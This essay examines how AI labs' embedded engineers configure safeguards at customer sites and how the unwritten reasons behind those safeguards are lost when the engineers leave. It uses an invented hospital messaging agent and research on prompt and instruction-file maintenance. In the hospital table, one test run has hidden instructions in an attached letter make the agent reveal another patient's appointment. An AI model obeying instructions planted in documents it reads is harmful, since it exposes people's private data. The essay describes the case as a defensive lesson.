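# Safety knowledge held by AI lab engineers embedded at customers, and what is lost when they leave

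## Embedded engineers and the safeguards they configure

An embedded engineer, usually called a "forward-deployed engineer" (FDE) in the industry, works for an AI lab, or for a deployment company tied to one, but does the job inside a customer's organisation. The customer may be a bank or a hospital group that wants to use the lab's model in its daily operations. Embedded engineers connect the model to the customer's data and software. In doing so, they make many choices that affect safety, such as what the model may read, what it may change, and which of its outputs a person has to approve. Some of these choices are recorded in code or documents, but others are remembered only by the engineers who made them, who eventually move on to another customer.

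### From Palantir to the AI labs

Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to governments and corporations, created the role of forward deployed engineer, though accounts differ on when. *Forward-deployed Job Titles* (Hollands, 2026) dates the title to 2011, when Palantir gave it to its solutions and integration engineers, who had previously had rather low status. Fourth Age's *What is a Forward Deployed Engineer, Anyway?* dates the role to about two decades ago, when the company was a start-up. Palantir also called these engineers "Deltas", and until 2016 it had more of them than ordinary software engineers, according to *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* (Orosz, 2025). One former Palantir engineer told Orosz about working on the final assembly line at Airbus.

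Installing software was only part of the embedded engineers' purpose. In *Who are Palantir FDEs?*, a thread on the company's forum, a self-described Palantir engineer of 14 years says that engineers learn in the field what works and what fails, and the company then builds those lessons into its core product. The same engineer complains that many firms now just rename their consultants and sales engineers as forward deployed engineers. This loop moves knowledge from the customer to the vendor. It does not ensure that the customer keeps that knowledge too, although the engineer is most enthusiastic about customers that set up such teams of their own.

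OpenAI established its version of the role in 2025, by Orosz's account, and other labs were soon hiring too. They did so because many companies with access to a powerful model could not make it work with their own data and routines. *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley* (Fore, 2026) reports, using figures from the labour-market firm Lightcast, that job postings for the role between January and August 2026 rose by more than 1,000% on the same months of 2025, compared with 13% for tech jobs as a whole.

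In May 2026 OpenAI launched a business for this work, the OpenAI Deployment Company, which it controls and majority-owns. OpenAI (2026) put the initial investment at more than $4 billion and said the purchase of Tomoro, an AI consulting firm, would bring in about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. The Deployment Company later agreed to buy Northslope, a firm whose founders came from Palantir. That deal takes its embedded engineering staff into the hundreds, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope*.

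Anthropic took a similar route with outside investors. *Building a new enterprise AI services company with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the venture's intended customers as mid-sized organisations, such as community banks and regional health systems, that lack the staff to build and run advanced AI systems. Hellman & Friedman (2026), one of the investors, announced that the venture opened in July under the name Ode with Anthropic, with the AI services firm Fractional AI as its core. Neither announcement gives a sum, but Fortune (2026) reported about $1.5 billion in committed capital. *AI: Frontier Labs' FDE Armies Battle for the Enterprise* (Parekh, 2026) cites the Wall Street Journal for a count of roughly 160 engineers. Customers without the staff to build a system may also lack the staff to take over the one Ode builds for them.

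The large cloud companies have programmes of similar size. Amazon committed $1 billion to an embedded engineering organisation within AWS, its cloud division, and plans to staff it with "thousands" of people. Microsoft is putting $2.5 billion into a business called Microsoft Frontier Company and says it will place 6,000 people with customers, including industry specialists as well as engineers. Google works more through other firms. It set aside $750 million for its cloud partners and promised to embed its own engineers alongside consultancies such as Accenture and Deloitte (Google Cloud, 2026). *The AI industry's answer to weak returns is consultants* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture and Google Cloud will train up to 1,000 engineers to install Google's business AI product on site. *Google Cloud's $750M Partner Bet* (Haranas, 2026) reports that by November Google was offering partners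 free training for the role. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, said in a post quoted by CIO Dive that the company was also hiring more embedded engineers of its own.

Adding these sums together would be a mistake, because Google's fund also pays for security assessments and sales incentives, and OpenAI will spend part of its $4 billion on buying companies. But they show that several of the largest AI firms now expect to provide engineers with the models they sell. Where a consultancy supplies some of those engineers, it becomes a third employer, besides the AI firm and the customer, that holds part of the knowledge about the deployment.

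### One engagement, from diagnostic to production

OpenAI's launch announcement describes a typical engagement. Engineers first assess where AI could create the most value for the customer. They then choose a few workflows to start with, together with the customer's leaders and operating teams. The engineers work inside the organisation to design, build, test and deploy production systems, which staff rely on for real work. This includes connecting the model to the customer's "data, tools, controls, and business processes".

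Most of the safety decisions fall in that last stage. OpenAI's job advertisement *Technical Deployment Lead, Forward Deployed Engineering (FDE)* describes it in more detail. The lead agrees with the customer on what the pilot covers and what results count as acceptable, then tests the security arrangements: permissions, access boundaries and whether an auditor could later reconstruct what the system did. The lead also plans the rollout and trains the people who will use the system. OpenAI wants this settled early so that a customer's constraints do not surface late in the project. An advertisement describes the work an employer hopes for, and a given engagement may go differently.

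Anthropic gives the example of a network of physician practices, where clinicians lose hours each day to documentation, medical coding and prior authorisations (requests to an insurer to approve a treatment in advance). Engineers work with clinicians and IT staff to build tools that fit the way they already work. Setting sensible limits on a tool requires the clinicians' knowledge of what good care requires and where time goes in a shift, as well as the engineers' knowledge of how the model tends to fail. They work out these limits in conversations that may leave little written record.

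At the Spanish bank BBVA, for example, the risk department had worked for months on an AI application for analysing credit risk when an OpenAI engineer joined. The engineer proposed a different design, which included AI agents whose only task was to evaluate and audit the output of other agents. Accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%, according to 赵, in *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, a Chinese article that relays a Wall Street Journal report. The figure comes from the bank, and the article does not explain how accuracy was measured. Still, the bank's staff knew credit risk and had spent months on the problem, so they presumably lacked knowledge of how to build with this kind of model. If 80% means that one output in five is still wrong, somebody at BBVA also needs to know which outputs to distrust.

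Small teams make these decisions, often with little oversight. In a listing quoted by Fore, Palantir tells applicants that they will work "with minimal supervision" on high-stakes projects. Anthropic's job advertisement *Forward Deployed Engineer* calls for people who "operate autonomously" and cope well with ambiguity. Longport's *Full Push for Enterprise AI Deployment! Following Microsoft, OpenAI Establishes "FDE Company"* cites Colin Jarvis, who runs OpenAI's internal programme, as saying that the company usually places one to five engineers in a team. When a team has only one engineer, that person may be the only one at the lab who knows why a deployment is set up the way it is.

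"Embedded" also suggests more time on site than many of these engineers spend. Anthropic expects them to travel 25% to 50% of the time, and OpenAI up to 50%. OpenAI's *Forward Deployed Engineer*, a London job advertisement, has each engineer running several deployments at once.

### How long they stay and what they leave

The labs publish very little about the end of an engagement. In its announcement of the Deployment Company, OpenAI promises "durable systems" that improve as new models arrive, but doesn't say how long engineers stay or who looks after the systems once they leave. The London advertisement covers only the work "from first prototype to stable production". Jarvis gives the only range for OpenAI, several months to several years depending on the depth of the project. Anthropic mentions supporting customers "over the long term" but doesn't specify a period.

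Amazon's engineers go to customers for 45 days at a time, Bensinger (2026) reported for Reuters in *Amazon's AWS commits $1 billion toward new unit for embedded AI engineers*, after an interview with the AWS vice president in charge. Quartz (2026) describes cycles of roughly 45 days, with one group of about five or six engineers at each client, whereas Bensinger writes of five to six groups, which would be a far larger presence. A customer might host more than one cycle, but if it hosts only one, its staff have about six weeks to learn how the system works.

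Amazon also gives the fullest list of what its engineers leave behind: the deployed systems, architecture documents, runbooks (step-by-step instructions for operating a system and handling faults) and trained "internal champions" among the customer's staff. During the project, the customer's engineers are supposed to progress from watching to building jointly to running the system alone. Amazon's engineers also install a knowledge graph, a structured map of the customer's data and the relations within it, which AI agents consult. The stated aim is to keep expertise in the customer's code instead of with "people who may leave".

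At least one vendor, Amazon, includes an answer to this problem in its sales pitch, but the pitch dates from the programme's launch and describes what Amazon intends to do. It is also unclear how much of the answer concerns safety. A knowledge graph can record what the customer's data mean, but Amazon does not say that it records why an engineer refused an agent access to a database, or what went wrong in testing before the engineer added an approval step. Amazon's agents also speed up every phase of building while engineers check and guide them. If the agents choose some of the settings, the departing engineer may not know the reasons for all of them. Google goes further, claiming that AI can automate part of embedded engineers' work, according to The Information's *Google Says Its AI Can Do the Work of Forward Deployed Engineers*.

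Anthropic's engineers leave working software, including "sub-agents" that handle parts of a task and "agent skills", which are packaged instructions for a kind of work. They also leave MCP servers, programs that link a model to outside data and tools through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. Like Palantir, both labs want their engineers to turn what they learn into reusable patterns. OpenAI asks for "tools, playbooks, or building blocks that others can use", and Anthropic wants the insights to go back to its own product and engineering teams. A playbook drawn from many deployments will probably help the lab's next customer more than the previous one, which needs to know the quirks of its own system.

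The word "handoff" does appear in one advertisement, Anthropic's since-closed posting for a *Head of Forward Deployed Engineering*. The new head was to "define clear handoff protocols" between the embedded engineers, Anthropic's customer-support teams and its partner firms. That list omits the customer's own staff, although the advertisement also mentions helping customers build their own AI capabilities. The new head was also to settle who owns software that Anthropic and a customer develop together. This contractual question affects safety because a customer without clear rights to the code may struggle to change it or give it to another vendor. Labs and customers generally keep their contracts private, so it is unclear from the public record whether those contracts require the engineers to write anything down. Amazon's promise of "self-sufficient" customers is notable partly because a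 vendor that expects follow-on work may have mixed feelings about making itself unnecessary.

Handover is the transfer of responsibility for a deployment from embedded engineers to the customer's staff or another vendor. For most of the programmes above, the public documents establish that engineers arrive and build, but give almost no detail about the handover.

### The parts of a safe configuration

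A safeguard is any software, rule or human routine that prevents, detects or limits harm from a deployment. A safe configuration is the whole set of choices that makes a deployment acceptably safe. OpenAI comes closest to naming these choices in its advertisement for a deployment lead, where it asks for good instincts about permissions, audit trails, data access boundaries and "rollout safety". The table gives a longer, complete list for a hypothetical agent that reads patient notes and drafts prior authorisation requests at a physicians' network.

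| Part | What someone has to decide | What it prevents in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Which records, tools and actions the agent can use | The agent opens files of unrelated patients or submits a request on its own |
| Prompt | The model's standing instructions, including when to stop and ask | The agent guesses a diagnosis code where the notes are unclear |
| Filters | Which inputs and outputs software blocks automatically | Patient details leave the network, or hidden instructions in an incoming document reach the agent |
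| Thresholds | The score or amount at which a filter blocks, or a case goes to a person | Doubtful requests slip through, or so many go to reviewers that they stop reading with care |
| Model version | Which release runs, and who approves a change | The agent's behaviour shifts overnight without a test |
| Monitoring | What the system logs, what triggers an alert, and who reads it | A recurring error goes unnoticed for weeks |
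| Human review | Which outputs a person approves, and what that person checks | A wrong request reaches the insurer and delays a treatment |

A careful engineer also opens the system to one clinic before the others, so that an early mistake harms few patients. BBVA's auditing agents work like a filter but make judgements somewhat like a reviewer's, so they do not fit neatly into any row.

These parts depend on one another. Suppose the engineer lets the agent read every note in a patient's file, including psychiatric ones, because a nurse reviews each request before it goes out and removes what the insurer doesn't need. A year later a manager drops the nurse's check to save time. The permission hasn't changed, but it is now unsafe. Only someone who knew why such a broad permission was acceptable would have foreseen the problem.

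A recorded reason would have served the same purpose. This is a written statement of why a setting has its value and what would go wrong if it changed. Runbooks and architecture documents can include such statements, but they don't have to. For example, a runbook can give instructions for restarting the agent but leave out why the nurse was there.

### Lab-side and customer-side safeguards

Embedded engineers are responsible for only some of what keeps a deployment safe. The lab also builds and runs safeguards for many customers at once. These lab-side safeguards include the training that makes a model refuse to help build a weapon, and misuse classifiers, which are separate programs that scan traffic for signs of abuse. Both keep working when an embedded engineer leaves a bank, because the people who maintain them work at the lab's headquarters and never depended on that engineer.

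Customer-side safeguards, such as permission lists, approval rules and the nurse's check, are set up for one deployment. The lab cannot supply them in advance because they depend on facts about the customer. Whether a clerk may see a given file depends on the clerk's job, and a $40,000 refund may be routine at one company and a sign of fraud at another. Even a well-trained model cannot distinguish these cases unless someone gives it that information or builds the limit into the system around it. Embedded engineers do this work, so the safeguards can suffer when they leave.

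The line between lab-side and customer-side safeguards is not always clear. A lab may supply a filter, which is a lab-side safeguard, but let each customer set its threshold. The lab and the customer also share control of the model version, since the lab decides what to release and when to retire an old model, and the customer decides, within those limits, when to switch. A model update, the replacement of a deployment's model with a newer version or another model, can therefore change the lab-side safeguards while every customer-side setting stays the same. Microsoft advertises that its customers can choose between models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft itself and others. A customer that changes supplier replaces the old lab's training with the new lab's, and its permissions and review rules then have to suit a model they weren't designed for.

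How long lab-side safeguards last therefore depends mostly on the lab. They matter when an engineer leaves mainly because the model would still refuse some requests even if every customer-side safeguard decayed. Those refusals would not stop an agent from sending the wrong patient's file to an insurer, since nothing in such a request looks like misuse. In some deployments, the engineers' presence is itself one of the safeguards, as under OpenAI's agreement with the US Department of War. More commonly, the engineers set up safeguards that are supposed to run without them.

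### Tacit and explicit knowledge

Whether the safeguards run without the engineers who configured them depends partly on whether the engineers' knowledge is explicit or tacit. Explicit knowledge has been set down in words, numbers, diagrams or code, so another person can use it without its author. Tacit knowledge has not been set down, though some of it easily could be and some perhaps never could. A single setting can involve both. Suppose a filter holds back any draft that scores above 0.8 on a risk scale. The number is explicit, and anyone who opens the configuration file can read it. The engineer first tried 0.9 and saw three bad requests get through in a week, but that history is tacit until someone writes it down. The engineer may also have developed a sense of which strange outputs are harmless and which precede a real failure, and that is much harder to write down.

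Customers almost automatically keep the explicit part of an engineer's knowledge, since the system cannot run without its code and settings. They can keep the tacit part only by hiring the engineer, learning from them or getting them to write it down, and the labs' public documents contain little about any of these. The loss may go unnoticed for some time. A permission list keeps blocking whatever it blocked on the engineer's last day, but a review routine works only while the reviewers know what to look for, and a threshold that suited one model can be wrong for its successor.

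## Why some safety choices are never written down

A customer who inherits a setting without an explanation can rarely tell why the explanation is missing. The engineer may have kept it secret, tried and failed to put it into words, or assumed that everyone there already knew. The reason matters at handover because one question can recover some of this knowledge, while the rest takes weeks of working side by side.

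Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, put forward the idea of tacit knowing in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and later summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't say how they do it. Polanyi was mainly interested in what a single person knows, while the sociologist Harry Collins uses the term to study how knowledge spreads through a group or fails to. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins recalls that he had never heard of Polanyi when he wrote his first paper, on scientists learning to build a laser. He borrowed the term after a referee told him he was writing about tacit knowledge.

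### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Collins divides tacit knowledge according to what stands in the way of telling it.

Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body. A cyclist can balance without being able to explain how, and a written explanation would not keep a beginner upright.

Collective tacit knowledge depends on living among other people and absorbing their conventions. In Collins's example, a machine can take over much of a master baker's work, but it cannot judge how far a loaf can depart from the ideal and still be acceptable, because that depends on what the baker's society expects of bread. Taber (2013) explains in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, a review of Collins's book on the subject, that Collins locates this knowledge in society as a whole, whose members' brains are connected much like the neurons in one brain.

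Collins describes relational tacit knowledge as tacit "for no deep reason". Somebody could put it into words but hasn't, because of the relationship between the people involved. One may be keeping a secret, for instance, or may not realise what the other needs to hear.

Collins thinks people could in principle spell out all relational and somatic knowledge. He sees no way to do this for collective knowledge by building gradually on what we know now, though he allows that some genius may yet find one. He published this scheme in 2010, well before language models that pick up many social conventions from text, so it is unclear how much of his distinction between people and machines still holds. His account of how people pass knowledge to each other doesn't depend on that distinction.

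Somatic knowledge plays little part in configuring an AI deployment. Collective knowledge plays a larger one, since an engineer needs some sense of what a hospital or a bank considers proper. Relational knowledge deserves the most attention because an organisation can do something about it. Collins says that people can easily make it explicit, at least a bit at a time. Until they do, it seems like any other tacit knowledge, and a newcomer can get it only by dealing with the person who has it. Collins came to believe that much of what the laser builders he studied knew was relational.

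### A hospital group's messaging agent

Suppose a hospital group uses an AI agent to answer patients' messages and book their appointments. Two embedded engineers, A and B, set it up and made 20 safety choices. The example is invented, but the choices are of ordinary kinds.

The engineers stored 12 of the choices with a reason for each. For example, the agent may not mention a test result until a doctor has discussed it with the patient, and a note next to that rule describes a trial run in which the agent announced a tumour by text message. They stored another five without a reason, so the hospital's IT staff can see each setting but not what it is for. The last three are not in any file and happen only because A or B does them out of habit.

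Nobody has written down the reasons for the remaining eight choices. Engineer A alone knows five of these reasons, engineer B alone knows two, and both know one.

| Choice | Form | Reason | Who knows it | Why it is unwritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot open attachments | Stored setting | In a test, hidden instructions in an attached letter made the agent reveal another patient's appointment | A and B | Concealed |
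| A message goes to a nurse if its urgency score exceeds 0.35, although the filter's default is 0.5 | Stored setting | At 0.5 the filter missed patients who played down serious symptoms | A | Too laborious to list |
| Sixty words and phrases send a message to a nurse whatever its score | Stored setting | Each entry goes back to a test message that the filter misjudged | A | Too laborious to list |
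| The agent can book dialysis sessions but cannot move them | Stored setting | In a test, it agreed to put a session back by a week | A | Importance not noticed |
| The agent sends nothing between 9 pm and 7 am | Stored setting | No nurse is on duty to see what the patient replies | B | Importance not noticed |
| Hold back each model update and first reread old messages alongside the new model's replies | Habit | One update made the replies too reassuring | A | Must be shown |
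| Read a sample of the weekend's conversations every Monday | Habit | Patients who can't reach a clinic describe symptoms to the agent, and its worst replies turn up there | A | Must be shown |
| Phone the booking desk when a clinic changes its hours | Habit | The calendar feed runs a day late, so the agent would book patients into a closed clinic | B | Importance not noticed |

A rate limit also stops the agent from sending more than 200 messages an hour. The engineers set it to keep down the bill for text messages, so it isn't among the 20 safety choices. But if a fault made the agent send every patient the wrong appointment time, the limit would mean that only a few hundred patients were affected in the first hour or two, and by then somebody would probably have noticed. The limit is therefore a safeguard, but neither the engineers nor the hospital's staff have realised this.

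After A leaves, the dialysis rule continues to work until somebody who doesn't understand it changes it, but the Monday reading stops at once.

### Why A and B left the reasons out

Collins's *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* gives five reasons why relational knowledge goes untold, and four of them appear in the last column of the table.

A and B never wrote down the reason for the rule on attachments because they wanted to conceal the weakness behind it. Many people can open the project's documents, and a description of the weakness would help an attacker. Their motive is respectable, but an engineer whose employer hopes for follow-on work could have a less respectable one. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, is interested in secrets because they blur the line between tacit and explicit knowledge. On Collins's account, a secret is tacit only in relation to particular people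 and circumstances. A and B can discuss the weakness in plain words, while the hospital's staff have no access to that knowledge. The label matters little for a handover, since the next person lacks the reason either way.

People can pass on some knowledge only by pointing at examples, because a description in words would be hopelessly complicated or vague. A's two habits involve this kind of knowledge. A looks for replies that are polite and medically correct but too reassuring. That description does not help a successor much. Seeing two replies to the same message would help more, one telling the patient that swelling is normal after an operation, and the other also telling the patient to call if it spreads.

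A's judgement is also partly collective, because the right amount of reassurance depends on the standards of the hospital's nurses, which A learned by spending time with them. Collins stresses that the three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together, and he objects when readers assign a whole craft to one of them. The labels in the table therefore show only the main obstacle. When A leaves, the nurses will still know how to talk to a worried patient, but the hospital will lose A's practice in spotting where a model falls short of their standard.

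The urgency threshold and the list of sixty phrases would take too long to explain. At ten minutes per phrase, A would need ten hours to write up the list alone. The task isn't difficult, but A has other work, and the hospital is paying for features that patients can use.

Collins uses the term "mismatched saliences" for cases where someone who knows something doesn't realize that others need to hear it. This explains three of the eight gaps at the hospital. A assumes that people who work in a hospital know the danger of delaying dialysis. The kidney nurses do, but the IT staff inherit the permission list, and they may mistake the rule for an oversight and correct it. B's rule against sending messages at night looks like courtesy. B also thinks of the phone calls to the booking desk as good manners, and would probably leave them out of a list of safety measures.

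These three reasons would be the easiest to record, since each takes only one sentence. But somebody has to ask the right question first, and the hospital's staff don't know enough about the system to ask it.

Even asking A the right question would not reveal that the rate limit protects patients. Collins's fifth reason is that people may not know that they hold a piece of knowledge, or that something they do matters. The engineers can state the limit and explain what it saves, but they do not know that it protects patients. If text messages become cheaper, a manager could ask A whether it is safe to raise the limit, and A would honestly say yes. The United States had a similar problem with Fogbank, a material for nuclear warheads whose original makers did not know which impurity made it work.

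If the example is at all realistic, the customer's main problem is neglect, and very little of what A and B know is impossible to put into words. The engineers deliberately withheld only one of the eight reasons. The other seven are ones they never got round to writing down, never thought to write down, or would need examples to convey.

### Prompt changes without explanations

Nobody appears to have published a count of the reasons recorded in a deployment that embedded engineers built for a customer. These systems are private, so the nearest evidence comes from open-source software, where anyone can read every change and the message its author attached to it.

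In *Prompting in the Wild*, Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024) studied how developers change the prompts inside their programs. They began with an existing collection of prompts from Python projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. They kept projects with at least 50 stars (a mark of popularity), ten contributors and six months of development, and traced the prompts through each project's history up to August 2024. They found 1,262 prompt changes in 243 projects.

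Developers save changes to a repository in batches called commits, each with a short message. The researchers used a language model to search the 931 commit messages in their data for any mention of a prompt change, and 204 of them (21.9%) contained one. This figure is a share of commit messages. The paper's summary describes it as the share of prompt changes that developers documented, but one commit can contain several prompt changes.

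The share that would help a successor is much lower. The researchers read the 204 messages and classed 142 as general, such as "Update prompts" or "Tweak prompts". Only 62, or 6.7% of all the commit messages, were specific, and some of those describe what changed without giving a purpose. Just two of the 62 concerned hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up, and three concerned adapting a prompt to a different model.

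Among changes to a particular component of a prompt, 60.4% concerned the instructions and constraints that steer the model's behaviour, which is where a safety rule would normally go. Developers added such instructions far more often than they removed them, and sometimes contradicted themselves. One prompt called for chapters of "a meaningful length and not short" but also contained the instruction "Keep it short!" The researchers confirmed only 15 inconsistencies of this kind among 1,262 changes, but they may have missed some because they used a language model to pick out the candidates.

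The researchers also tried to test whether changes to prompts did what the developers intended. Of 101 projects with documented changes, only seven had test cases or sample inputs that the researchers could run. The model's responses changed as intended in four of these, didn't change in two, and changed in a way the developer hadn't asked for in one. Seven cases are too few for a success rate. The lack of tests in the other 94 projects still matters, because a successor with neither a reason for a change nor a way to test it has little to go on except trial and error.

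The study is a limited guide to what happens at a hospital or a bank. Developers may explain a change in a discussion thread or a design document instead of the commit message, and a regulated customer may insist on better records than a volunteer project keeps. The data also predate most of today's agents. These projects all had at least ten contributors, though, who had good reason to leave notes for each other, while a team of one or two embedded engineers can rely more on memory.

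### Instruction files for coding agents

Later research has moved from prompts inside programs to instruction files for coding agents. These are plain text files, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that an agent reads when it starts work on a project. They are closer to what an embedded engineer writes because they tell an agent how to behave in a particular setting.

Many projects have no such file. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) found agent instructions in 26.3% of repositories in a census of 22,854 popular ones. The share is higher among projects known to use coding agents. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam et al., 2026) sampled 1,000 such repositories and found files in 66.2% of the more popular half and 50.2% of the less popular half.

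Where the files exist, most don't mention security. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, collected 2,303 files from 1,925 repositories. Two people independently labeled a sample of 332, and a third settled disagreements. In that sample, 75.9% of the files had instructions on testing and 14.8% had instructions on security. Shanto and colleagues examined 3,387 files a year later and found a section on security or secrets in 29.9%, averaged over four file formats. The figure ranged from 21.5% for the Cursor coding tool's files to 36.3% for AGENTS.md. Developers may have improved, but the two teams also drew their samples and defined their categories differently, so the rise is uncertain.

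A missing section does not prove that a project lacks safeguards, because its developers may enforce their rules with access permissions, which an instruction file need not describe. Security in a software project mostly means things like keeping passwords out of the code, so the percentages can't be applied to patient safety. They do indicate that people writing instructions for an agent start with how to get the work done.

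Shanto and colleagues also found that these files depend heavily on individual people. The typical file had one author, and the most active contributor made between 89% and 96% of the changes on average, depending on the format. Averaged across formats, only 18.8% of files named an owner or a contact, so readers often couldn't tell from the file whom to ask. 40.4% of files had only one modification in the available records, though this alone doesn't mean they were out of date.

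Projects that use several agents often keep several instruction files, and the guidance in them can diverge over time. The researchers compared 386 pairs of sections on the same topic and found that 16.1% gave different guidance, although none flatly contradicted each other. In one location-tracking app, for example, one file requires agents to check code formatting with Prettier, while the other requires Biome. Without a recorded reason, an outsider can't tell whether the difference is deliberate or somebody updated one file and forgot the other.

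Even a clearly written security rule can leave out whether anything enforces it, which a successor needs to know. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, searched 481 CLAUDE.md files for sentences with words like "must" and "never", and a language model classed 870 of these as security rules. Depending on how close the match had to be, about 4% to 16% of those rules matched a control built into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that can block an action outright. Two security practitioners checked a sample of the judgements without seeing the model's answers. The method caught about two thirds of the security rules that a person found by reading whole files, so the percentages apply only to the rules it caught.

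Yan's examples include the instructions "never run npm publish", which forbids the agent to release a software package, and "never put customer secrets in logs". A developer can back up the first with a setting that blocks the command every time, but the second depends on the model to recognise a secret. Both are plain sentences in the same file, and readers can't tell from the file which one has a control behind it. Similarly, if A had put the dialysis rule in the agent's prompt instead of the permission list, the hospital's staff could have read the rule without knowing how far to rely on it.

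### How instructions outlive their reasons

Instruction files grow, possibly because the reasons behind the instructions are lost. In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) tracked 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 repositories. On average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime. Only 0.9% of the instructions contained a phrase that introduces a reason, such as "because" or "so that".

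That count came from a keyword search, which misses reasons that developers worded differently or stored elsewhere, such as in a commit message. The true share of recorded reasons is therefore probably higher. Still, the invented hospital, where A and B recorded reasons for 12 of 20 choices, looks well documented by comparison.

Chakrabarti says the growth happens because adding an instruction is easy, whereas deleting one safely requires knowing why it's there. Testing is a poor substitute for that knowledge, because two instructions may guard against the same failure, so that removing either one does no harm but removing both does. A full check would have to try every combination, of which there are 2ⁿ for n instructions, or about 550 billion for the 39 instructions in the median file.

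If people forget reasons over time, older instructions should be less likely to disappear, because fewer people can justify removing them. Chakrabarti models the chance that a maintainer deletes an instruction at age *a*, counted in commits to the file, as

h(a) = s × e^(−ba)

Here *s* is the chance that the instruction is unnecessary, and e^(−ba) is the chance that somebody can still recover the reason for it. The estimates from the data are 0.072 for *s* and 0.222 for *b*, so the chance of recovering a reason halves every 3.1 commits (ln 2 ÷ 0.222). The risk of deletion also falls by about a fifth with each commit, quickly enough that, under the model, 74.5% of instructions are never deleted one at a time.

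Chakrabarti inferred the forgetting from the pattern of deletions, since nobody had observed it directly, and checked this inference against other explanations. For example, if people mostly deleted instructions because they had gone out of date, older instructions should have been more likely to be deleted, but they were less likely. People also deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, which fits the idea that people who write instructions remember the reasons for them longer than anyone else does.

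Developers eventually clear out these files, but they tend to do it all at once. About two thirds of deleted instructions disappeared in mass rewrites, commits that removed at least three quarters of a file. Some of what they cut turned out to be necessary. When developers later added an instruction that repeated an earlier one, 60% of the time they were restoring something a mass rewrite had removed. Files with at least one recorded reason went through mass rewrites 33% less often, after adjusting for file size and age. This doesn't establish that recording reasons prevents rewrites, because careful teams may be better at both recording reasons and maintaining their files.

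Chakrabarti's experiment gives stronger evidence. An AI maintainer tried to work out hidden requirements by adding and deleting instructions in a prompt, with only general feedback that a response had failed. Some maintainers could add a comment to each instruction explaining what prompted it, which the next maintainer could read. After 51 rounds, prompts without comments were 211.3% larger than the reference set of instructions, while prompts with comments were 1.4% larger. Both met 44% of the hidden requirements. The tasks were tiny, with two or three instructions in the reference set, and the requirements never changed, so a real deployment would be much harder to maintain.

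In a shorter version of the experiment, some maintainers received comments from unrelated tasks as a control. They cut their prompts as much as maintainers with the proper comments did, but met 5.1 percentage points fewer of the requirements. Wrong reasons can apparently make AI maintainers, and perhaps people, too willing to delete. An invented explanation of the hospital's dialysis rule might therefore be more dangerous than no explanation, because it would give the IT staff false grounds for removing the rule.

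### Standards that emerge during grading

Written instructions often leave out the standard for judging the agent's output, as well as the reasons behind the instructions. *Structural Quality Gaps in Practitioner AI Governance Prompts* (2026) found that practitioners reliably tell agents what to do and which tools to use, but rarely specify how to treat different kinds of input or how the agent can tell whether its output is good enough.

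One explanation is that people don't fully know their standards until they have seen some output. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports this from a study of EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a model's output. Nine practitioners who had built products with language models used it to check how well a model identified and described the well-known people, companies and other entities mentioned in 100 tweets. They had up to 40 minutes to choose criteria, grade a sample of outputs as good or bad, and see how closely the tool's checks agreed with their grades.

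Participants changed their criteria as they graded outputs, which the researchers call "criteria drift". "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. Five of the nine participants added criteria after seeing types of bad output they hadn't expected, and five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants first rejected any response that included an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing more responses, they wanted to accept those in which most entities were proper nouns.

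Participants also had criteria they hadn't put into words, and these could conflict. Everyone wanted to keep hashtags out of the results, but one participant wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to list Nike without the hash sign. The tool gave both the same check, which looked for the hash character and suited only the second participant. In a customer's organisation, one engineer could pass on a rule as short as "no hashtags" to the next, with both believing they agreed on what it meant.

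Nine volunteers who answered a Twitter post are a small sample, and they had less than an hour with an unfamiliar task. Their criteria might have settled with more time, but Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because the participants were adapting their criteria to the particular outputs in front of them, and new outputs would keep arriving. The researchers compare this to teachers revising a marking scheme as they discover their students' mistakes.

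More recent work has mostly built on the finding rather than tested it. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a scoring tool designed on the assumption that users discover their criteria while looking at outputs. *RubricCraft* (2026) tries to derive criteria without the user's grades, using the differences between several attempts at the same task. This could reveal a standard that an engineer would otherwise leave unstated. But two replies can differ in many ways, and someone still has to decide which differences matter to a patient.

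If the engineers and the customer agree early on what counts as an acceptable result, as OpenAI wants, their document can't include criteria that emerge only once the system is running, a problem known as criteria drift. A began objecting to over-reassuring replies only when a model update produced some, long after the hospital had approved its list of requirements. To keep the list complete, A would have had to update it after every such discovery.

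The customer's own experts could also learn to recognise bad replies if shown enough examples. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study of a team building a chatbot, describes sessions in which experts compared the chatbot's answers with an automated judge's scores. The experts disagreed with some of the scores and made the criteria more descriptive. However, they could not immediately see how changing a criterion affected the scores, so most of their revisions were minor.

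## Why written instructions were not enough to build a laser

If engineer A had found the time to write everything up before leaving the hospital, the staff would have had much better documents, but they might still have struggled. In the early 1970s, physicists who wanted to copy a new kind of laser could read articles and internal reports by people who had built one. In *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins reported that he had met nobody who got the laser working from written sources alone.

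### A laser that either fired or didn't

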